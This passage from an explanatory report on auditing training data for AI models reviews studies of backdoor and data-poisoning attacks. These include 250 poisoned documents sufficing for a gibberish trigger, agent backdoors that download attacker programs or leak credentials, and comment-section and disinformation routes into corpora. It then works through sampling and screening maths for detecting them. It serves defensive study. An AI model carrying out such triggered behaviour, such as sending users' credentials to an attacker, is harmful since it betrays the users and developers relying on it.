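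The corrections raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when revising the questions, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give. Even so, the original key had clearly marked many correct answers wrong.

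FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, needed a similar overhaul. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. Mathematicians had written and vetted all of them. Fewer people can check the answers to harder questions, so even problems written by experts need an audit.

Having experts review a whole benchmark is expensive. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a way to spend less by predicting which labels are likely to change on review and how much each change would affect the final score. Experts then start with the labels from which they would learn most about the score. One application is wildlife monitoring, where payments depend on measures calculated from many thousands of sensor records. The approach resembles the European Medicines Agency's advice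 to concentrate on the data that a trial's conclusions depend on, but it also quantifies each record's importance.

### Annotators as trial centres

Paid annotators are the closest match to trial centres, but an auditor can give them questions with known answers, which is rarely possible in a trial.

Developers mix these *hidden test questions* into an annotator's ordinary work. Suppose each annotator receives 20 of them, each with two possible answers, and must get at least 16 right. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of passing, and someone who is right 95% of the time has about a 0.3% chance of failing. Twenty questions are enough to tell guessers from careful annotators, but not to tell 90% accuracy from 95%.

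Test questions have to look like all the others, or annotators will answer only those carefully. Annotators may also share the answers. Because test questions need undisputed answers, they tend to be easy, so an annotator can pass them all while doing poor work on harder cases.

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's error rates without known answers. Several people label the same items, and the estimates come from the pattern of their disagreements. Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, label 100 comments as toxic or fine.

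| A | B | C | Number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | toxic | toxic | 30 |
| toxic | toxic | fine | 10 |
| toxic | fine | toxic | 10 |
| toxic | fine | fine | 10 |
| fine | fine | fine | 40 |

The method can start from a majority vote, which labels 50 comments toxic and 50 fine. Judged by that vote, A flags every toxic comment but also 10 of the fine ones (20%). B and C each flag 40 of the toxic comments (80%) and none of the fine ones.

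The next step uses these rates to re-estimate how likely each comment is to be toxic. A alone flagged ten comments. The probability that such a comment is toxic and both B and C missed it is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability that it is fine and A raised a false alarm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.10. The chance that it is toxic is therefore 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about 17%, whereas the majority vote had treated it as certainly fine.

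The method then recalculates the error rates, counting each of these comments as 17% toxic, and uses the new rates to re-estimate the chance that each is toxic. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. In this example, the chance settles at 33%. B and C turn out to catch 75% of toxic comments, not 80%, and A's false-positive rate falls from 20% to 14%. The majority vote had overstated B's and C's detection rates because it counted the toxic comments that both of them missed as fine.

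With only two annotators, such as the two Czech readers of HPLT 3.0, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which. Even with three or more, the method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If B and C both copy their answers from the same language model, they will make the same mistakes, and the method will rate them as skilled because they agree and rate A, who worked honestly, as careless.

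For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from paid online workers, and 44% said they had seen signs of language-model use in their data. Almost all of those researchers had expected it, but half had not known what precautions to take. The survey does not measure what share of the answers came from a model, because a researcher who noticed one suspicious worker counts the same as one who noticed hundreds. Researchers who had experienced the problem may also have been more willing to respond.

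Researchers most often detected machine-written answers by their style or by how quickly workers finished. Both are only warning signs. A fast worker may be experienced, and a worker who rewords a model's answer and waits a few minutes to submit it will trigger neither. Hidden test questions help little, since a good model will get most of them right. Too little variation, as at centre 2013, may be a more promising sign. For example, supposedly independent workers might give answers with the same structure and the same unusual mistakes. A developer could test how well this sign works by planting some machine-written answers among the others.

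## Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents, and the limits of sampling

A modest random sample will usually include faults as common as the errors that monitors correct in clinical trials, which affect about 1.1% of values, but a backdoor can take far fewer bad documents. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, and so would have to write more documents as corpora grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the corpus.

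### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest models received about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and trained each version three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

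Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the *perplexity* of what it wrote next, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had noticeably degraded.

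With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's text, the share earlier studies assumed, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

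The team then tested a different attack, which made the model switch from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed training from a version saved halfway through and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The study's main limit is that its central backdoor produced only gibberish. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and calls such behaviour "low-stakes". The team chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours can be measured only after fine-tuning. The corpora were also small by current standards. Dolma 3's final mix has about 23 times as many tokens as the largest of them, so applying the 250-document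 figure to a modern corpus is an extrapolation.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. The attack reached a success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

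A curve the team fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. The team cautions that many other curves would fit about as well. Training settings mattered much more. When the team cut the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model, to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

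More complicated behaviours can take more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

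An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general would need more poisoned documents to do the same damage to a larger corpus. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining text and measured how well the models then predicted clean text. The loss of quality grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share. An ordinary random sample would therefore be likely to include some of the poisoned documents.

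### Whether a backdoor survives clean training

A developer rarely releases a model straight after pretraining, so a backdoor has to survive the later stages. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came at the start, about 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

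The team also simulated alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%. These examples directly opposed the behaviour that the attack had taught. Ordinary safety training similarly opposes compliance with harmful requests, but it may not affect a behaviour that the developer has not thought of.

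However, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish survived alignment training when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through a fuller sequence of training. The backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model to perform tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer, in three further stages that were modelled on the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 and used only clean data.

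The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

They tested each model on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, sampling 32 responses to each. Their headline measure counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of the 32 responses contained the malicious command. The table gives this figure and the success rate per response, both after the final stage of training and averaged over three training runs.

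| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | At least one success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline measure suits an attacker who can reach many users and needs only one success, but the rate per try better reflects the risk to a single user making a single request. The successes were concentrated on certain prompts. If the tries had been independent, the rare string's 1.8% success rate per try in the largest model would have produced at least one success on roughly 40% of prompts, not 10.5%. Someone testing a model for a backdoor should therefore use many different prompts rather than repeat a few.

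Normal tests did not reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the fully trained agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries.

The attack worked better on larger models, which is worrying because the leading models are far larger than those tested. But Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for poison that made a model favour one named option over another. After fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the poison and the later training, so we cannot safely extend either trend to the largest models.

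### How much an auditor must read

Suppose a corpus contains *k* poisoned documents. An auditor reads a random fraction *f* of the corpus and recognises a poisoned document with probability *s*, the sensitivity. The auditor then has a probability *fs* of finding any particular poisoned document, and 1 − *fs* of missing it. If the auditor's chances of recognising different documents are independent, the probability of missing all of them is (1 − *fs*)ᵏ, so

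probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ᵏ.

For a 95% chance of success, the auditor sets (1 − *fs*)ᵏ to 0.05 and solves for *f*:

*f* = (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)) ÷ *s*.

With 250 poisoned documents and a reader who recognizes every poisoned document they read, 0.05^(1/250) is about 0.988, so *f* is about 1.2%. In a corpus of a billion documents, that means reading 12 million. If they averaged about 550 words, like the web documents in K2-V2, one person would need roughly 220 years to read them.

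For large *k*, the formula is close to 3 ÷ (*ks*), which is another form of the rule of three. Here the number of bad documents is fixed rather than their share, so the sample has to grow in proportion to the corpus. Dolma 3's final mix has 3.87 billion documents, so the sample would have to be 46 million documents.

The next table shows the chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents among a billion.

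| Documents read | Perfect reader | Reader who recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 million | 22% | 12% |
| 12 million | 95% | 78% |
| 24 million | 99.8% | 95% |

A reader who recognises only half of the poisoned documents has to read twice as many documents for the same chance of finding an attack. Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes an independent chance of recognising each poisoned document. Documents by the same attacker probably share a disguise, so a reader who is fooled by one may be fooled by all. If the reader always sees through half of all disguises and never sees through the others, the average sensitivity is still 50%, but the chance of finding an attack can never exceed 50%, however many documents they read.

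Document length also matters. The documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, but Anthropic points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into a corpus could make that page longer. An auditor who samples whole documents would then have fewer chances to find the poison, so sampling passages of equal length is safer.

### What the reader has to recognise

Sensitivity depends heavily on the attack. Most readers would notice several hundred random tokens in the middle of a document. The most effective poison in the agent experiment was ordinary prose that looked like technical documentation, which worked much better than poison written as conversations between a user and an agent. To catch it, a reader would have to notice one odd instruction in an otherwise plausible text.

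Using a language model as the reader would cost less, but may also reduce sensitivity. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected text and code from a service that generates subtly false material to spoil AI training data. Three people independently checked 322 items for errors such as false facts and broken logic. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human verdicts much less, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57. These figures measure agreement rather than sensitivity, but they suggest that auditors should test a model's judgement before relying on it to read millions of documents.

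Some poisoned data contains nothing that a reader could recognise as poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

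Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped by providing a contrast. When every example contains the name, nothing in the data links the German trait to the name rather than to the task of continuing lists. Adding examples with neither the name nor the trait makes the name stand out.

This means that a document can look harmless, and be harmless when a model trains only on it and similar documents, but still contribute to a backdoor when a model trains on the full corpus. An auditor who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a small model on it should therefore also test it mixed with clean data of the same kind. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the evidence comes from fine-tuning and a small image classifier, not from pretraining.

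### Sampling against larger attacks

Hu and colleagues also trained models with fewer poisoned documents. For each number of poisoned documents, the table shows the highest success rate they found after all the clean training, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries. It also shows how many documents a perfect reader would need to read for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one if that number were hidden in a billion documents.

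| Poisoned documents | Highest success rate | Documents to read, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 12 million |
| 2,500 | 1.4% | 1.2 million |
| 50,000 | 20.8% | 60,000 |
| About 500,000 | 92.7% | 6,000 |

The success rates in the first three rows are rough because each comes from a single training run. They also mix model sizes and triggers. With 50,000 documents, for example, the rare string succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but on only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model. The result for 250 documents is more consistent, with no successes in any of five runs. By the rule of three, no successes on about 1,000 prompts means each model's true success rate was probably below 0.3%.

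If these numbers held for larger corpora, sampling would be more useful than the figure of 250 suggests. One person could read 6,000 documents in under six weeks and would probably find the strongest attack in the table. Nobody could realistically read the 12 million needed to find an attack of 250 documents, but in this experiment an attack of that size had no measurable effect on the finished agent.

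There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, Hu and colleagues did not test whether the strongest attack would still need 500,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. If a fixed number is enough for this backdoor too, the share of the corpus an attacker needs to poison will fall as corpora grow. Second, a simpler backdoor might survive with much less poison. In the 2024 study, the gibberish backdoor survived with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, and an auditor would need to sample about 300,000 passages of equal length to find poison at that rate.

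### Screening everything

Software can check every document, so auditors don't need to choose a sample, but false alarms become a problem. Suppose a screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a corpus of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents would be poisoned. At the reading speed used above, one person would need about 18 years to check them all.

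An auditor who only wants to know whether the corpus contains poison does not have to check every flagged document. The screen flags 90% of poisoned documents and 0.1% of the rest, so poison is about 900 times as common among flagged documents as in the whole corpus. A reader who never misses poison would have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document after reading about 13,000 randomly chosen flagged documents, which would take about three months. Sampling from the whole corpus would require reading 12 million.

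The gain depends on the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-positive rate, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a generous assumption. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a poison filter for pairs of images and text. On data with no poison, the filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single sources and 20% of those from a mixture of sources. At a false-positive rate of 5%, even a screen with 90% sensitivity would make poison only 18 times as common among flagged documents as in the whole corpus, and the reader would have to read about 660,000 documents. A web corpus is also a mixture of sources, so the 20% figure may be more relevant.

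The filters that developers already use do almost nothing to narrow the search for poison. Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned examples through the filters and curation pipelines of well-known corpora. The survival rates of poisoned and matching clean examples never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. If a filter removes poisoned and clean text at about the same rate, the text it rejects is no richer in poison than the rest of the corpus.

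Full screening works much better when the auditor knows exactly what to look for. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, for pages from one website that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated text, and found a single page. A random sample of 1.2% of those documents would have had a 1.2% chance of including it.

### Finding poison and removing enough of it

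An auditor needs to find only one poisoned document to detect an attack, but the developer has to remove enough of them that the rest no longer work. A larger attack is therefore easier to detect but harder to remove.

A developer could delete everything flagged by the screen with 90% sensitivity, without reading any of it, and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. On average, 25 of the 250 poisoned documents would remain, well below the 100 that failed to produce gibberish in the experiments. But if the attacker had planted 2,500 documents, 250 would remain, enough for the backdoor to work.

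To leave no more than 100 of *k* poisoned documents on average, a screen needs a sensitivity of at least 1 − 100 ÷ *k*. That is 60% for an attack with 250 documents, 96% for 2,500 and 99% for 10,000. The threshold of 100 applies only to the gibberish backdoor. A developer does not know which behaviour an attacker has chosen, so they cannot know how many remaining documents would be safe.

Deleting flagged documents without reading them also discards more clean data when the screen is less precise. At the false-positive rates reported in *TraceGuard*, the developer would lose between a twentieth and a fifth of the clean data. If the screen tends to flag unusual text, the losses could include much of the data in a small language or on a specialised subject.

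A better approach is to use one discovery to find the rest, as in the audit of Slovak web pages. In the gibberish experiment, all the poisoned documents contained the same trigger phrase, so an auditor who found one document could search the corpus for that phrase. In the agent experiment, the file paths varied and looked harmless, but the malicious command always contained the same web address. Such a search fails if the poisoned documents share no distinctive feature. The lists of numbers, for example, shared only an ordinary first name.

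Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to commit to their documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Developers benefit from this only if they keep the exact training corpus and can search it again when a new kind of attack is discovered. By then, a model may already have been trained on the poisoned documents. Deleting them would protect the next model, but the developer would still have to retrain the current one or try to train the backdoor out of it.

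## Poisoned comments on ordinary web pages: ranking sources by risk

An auditor who knew where attackers were likely to plant poison could read those documents first instead of sampling the whole corpus. Trial sponsors try to do the same when they send monitors to the centres with the most warning signs. An auditor of training data needs to know which pages outsiders can write on and how often what they write ends up in a finished corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated both for the comment sections of ordinary websites.

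### Three probabilities

The attacker in Graf and colleagues' study has no access to a developer's data or systems and can only post comments with automated tools, as spammers do. For a comment to reach a corpus, the page must contain comments, the text-extraction software must keep them, and the page must pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplied the three probabilities.

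They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and detected comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real websites, they simulated the rest of the attack. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with questions and answers averaging about 38 words, then ran the copies through the tools that Ai2 had used for Dolma 3. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Only 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the general rules, the English-language filter and the quality filter. The result is

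0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who chose pages blindly would therefore have to try about 190,000 to place the 250 documents that can be enough for a simple backdoor. Graf and colleagues think automated tools could do this.

They compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, a target in earlier research, which supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison is rough because the figure for comments is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's is a share of a corpus from which filters have already removed most pages. Comments could therefore make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. On the other hand, the 3.4% includes every page with comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a separate count in the study's appendix, only 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the 0.13%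 would fall to 0.03%. The simulation also leaves out moderators and spam filters that might delete a comment before the crawler arrives.

Breaking the risk into steps can also rule out a possible route for poisoning. Advertising is one to check because advertisers, like commenters, put their own material on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages. They found that 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement, because a browser fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction does not reach, and the few slots with readable text contained nothing written by an advertiser. The extraction probability is practically zero, so an auditor can give these advertisements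 a low priority however many pages carry them. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves.

### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues measured the harm that planted comments could do by training models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the average rise in this rate across three pairs of rivals when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. The fine-tuning data contained no poison.

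| Model size (parameters) | Rise before fine-tuning (points) | Rise after fine-tuning (points) | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Each test used only 20 new statements per pair, so the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance. The poison in the table was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. When the team removed the user and assistant labels, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

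An attacker would struggle to supply this much poison through comments. A 38-word comment is about 50 tokens, so if 0.13% of the documents in Dolma 3's final mix each contained one, the poison would make up about 0.004% of the tokens. The team also tested shares below and above that figure, 0.001% and 0.01%. In the largest model, these raised the preference by 11.2 and 18.7 points before fine-tuning, but by only 2.3 and 3.3 points afterwards. Comments could therefore plausibly sway a base model, but the team found little lasting effect on its larger models and did not test whether comments can plant a backdoor.

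Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this practice, a claim favouring one company survived in 65% of documents, the trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers in 7%, and strings of random characters in about 1%. Rewriting may therefore protect against backdoors that depend on an exact string, but much less against slanted opinions.

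### Reading the risky pages first

Suppose that a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, all on pages with comments, and that such pages make up 3.4% of the corpus, or 34 million documents, as they did in the crawl. For a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document, a reader who recognizes every one would have to read about 1.2% of the pages with comments. That is about 400,000 documents, compared with 12 million for the whole corpus. One person could read 400,000 documents in about seven years, and a team of eight in about one. The work would take less time if the extraction software marked which text came from comments, because the team could skip the articles.

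If the ranking is wrong and the poison is in the articles on other sites, the same 400,000 readings will find nothing. To see why, let the auditor read a fraction *f* of the risky pages, which contain *k* poisoned documents, and a fraction *g* of all the others, which contain *m*. The probability of missing everything is

(1 − *f*)ᵏ × (1 − *g*)ᵐ.

If the auditor reads only risky pages, *g* is zero and the second factor is 1, however large *m* is. A clean result then gives no information about the other 966 million documents.

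Auditors can move some of the readings to the rest of the corpus with little loss, because the last few thousand readings of risky pages add little to the chance of detection. The earlier readings have probably already found any poison in those pages. The table compares three ways of allocating 400,000 readings.

| Location of the poison | All on risky pages | 360,000 on risky pages, 40,000 elsewhere | Spread evenly over the corpus |
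|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, all on risky pages | 95% | 93% | 10% |
| 250 documents, all elsewhere | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 50,000 documents, all elsewhere | 0% | 87% | Over 99% |

The 40,000 random readings reduce the chance of finding the expected attack by about two percentage points. They would almost certainly miss a small attack elsewhere, but would probably detect an attack of 50,000 documents, the smallest number at which the agent backdoor had more than slight success after clean training. They would also reveal more common faults that nobody had thought to rank for. Like the visits to unflagged centres in TEMPER, they also test the ranking. An auditor who finds as many faults per thousand documents in the random part as on the risky pages should stop trusting the ranking.

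How much of the auditor's reading should be spread across all sources, rather than concentrated on the riskiest, depends partly on what attackers know and can do. If attackers know which pages the auditor reads least and can write there just as easily, they will put their poison there. The auditor's best response is then to give every document the same chance of selection, which makes the ranking useless. Few attackers have that much freedom, since posting a comment on someone else's blog is much easier than changing its articles. A ranking based on where outsiders can write should therefore stay useful longer than one based on wording or layout, which attackers can easily change.

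Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

### Attempts to influence search-based answers

People are already trying to feed false material to AI systems, but most evidence that this works comes from chatbots that search the web while answering. A false page can change such a chatbot's answer within hours without entering any training corpus, so auditing training data would not prevent this.

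One of the groups involved is r/poisonai, a Reddit community. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that it had gained 46,000 followers since January. In June 2026, posts there falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies after JD Vance bit him. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim and cited a false news article. DuckDuckGo said that the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. The citation suggests that the error came from search rather than training.

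Speed is another clue. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for a developer to have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model, even though the post's title refers to training data.

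Companies use similar methods to sell things. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes peptide sellers spamming a Reddit community of "biohackers".

States and their contractors work on a larger scale. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published about a hundred reports in nine days. A researcher found that an advertising firm had created the site and the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. These findings show an attempt to influence chatbots but don't show that it worked.

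The best-known case is the Pravda network, which Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes as 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a small test of that claim a month later, in which only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots supported disinformation and 8% cited the network's sites. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The study attributes the citations to these "data voids", not to successful manipulation of the models. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for including in its count answers that labelled the claims as false.

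Two later studies found higher rates. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The Index deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage, which probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 70%. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise as the election approached, and the study attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

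### Evidence of an effect through training

False material has to reach a corpus before it can influence a model through training. Zhang and colleagues followed the output of three tools that website owners can use against AI crawlers. One is Poison Fountain, a service that generates new, subtly wrong text or code for each request. Human reviewers found defects in about two-thirds of its code. A public curation pipeline, which checked the form of code but not whether it worked, still passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

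Little of this material seems to have reached corpora so far. In six monthly crawls in 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that Reddit users had named as sources of such text, and only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on the material, so nobody yet knows whether it changes a model's behaviour.

They suggest that developers use these public disclosures to identify risky sources. But Common Crawl also held 4,353 documents from two sites that none of the Reddit posts had disclosed, both run by the developer of another of the tools. These documents made up 88.5% of the tool output they found in the archive, so an auditor who checked only the disclosed sites would have missed most of it. However, the filters they tested remove nearly all of that tool's text.

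The strongest evidence of an effect through training concerns ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Commercial models completed 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from such news, a rate at least as high as for phrases from general web text. This suggests that the models had trained on the news.

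The team then continued pretraining an open model, Llama-2-13b, on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese questions about politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. This is direct evidence that such text can change a model. The effect may differ in size for commercial models, where the same text is scattered among trillions of other training tokens. The news may also have been written only for human readers, so its influence on models need not be deliberate.

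Material this common is easy to find by random sampling, unlike a small backdoor. A random sample of 300 Chinese documents would contain about five with matching passages. Recognising them is harder because an official news report can look like any other, so Waight and colleagues needed a collection of known state media for comparison.

The risk also varies between languages and over time. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for the websites of state media, including independent public broadcasters. These sites supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus. Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest rise mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. A ranking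 of sources can therefore go out of date even if attackers do nothing new.

Some developers already filter by this kind of risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text on certain topics, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views and makes crawled text on those topics one-sided. This filter may also discard independent writing in Russian. The developer could estimate how much by reading a random sample of the removed documents.

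## Testing whether screens find planted poison

Ranking sources by risk does not help when an attacker poisons a source the auditor did not expect them to target. Software can instead screen every document for signs of poison. To measure a screen's sensitivity and false-positive rate, researchers plant poison in a dataset and count what the screen flags, much as TransCelerate did with invented patients. Most of the screens they have tested flag text that is improbable, that a model represents in an unusual way, that a language model judge rejects, or that changes the trained model more than other documents do.

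### Improbable text

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity, which Souly and colleagues used to recognise gibberish, summarises these probabilities for a whole text. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. Replacing the last token with a strange string that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to 11. An auditor calculates the perplexity of every document, using a model they trust, and removes the documents above a threshold. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also compares the two halves of each text, on the reasoning that poisoned writing is less even. That paper concerns documents that a chatbot looks up rather than training data.

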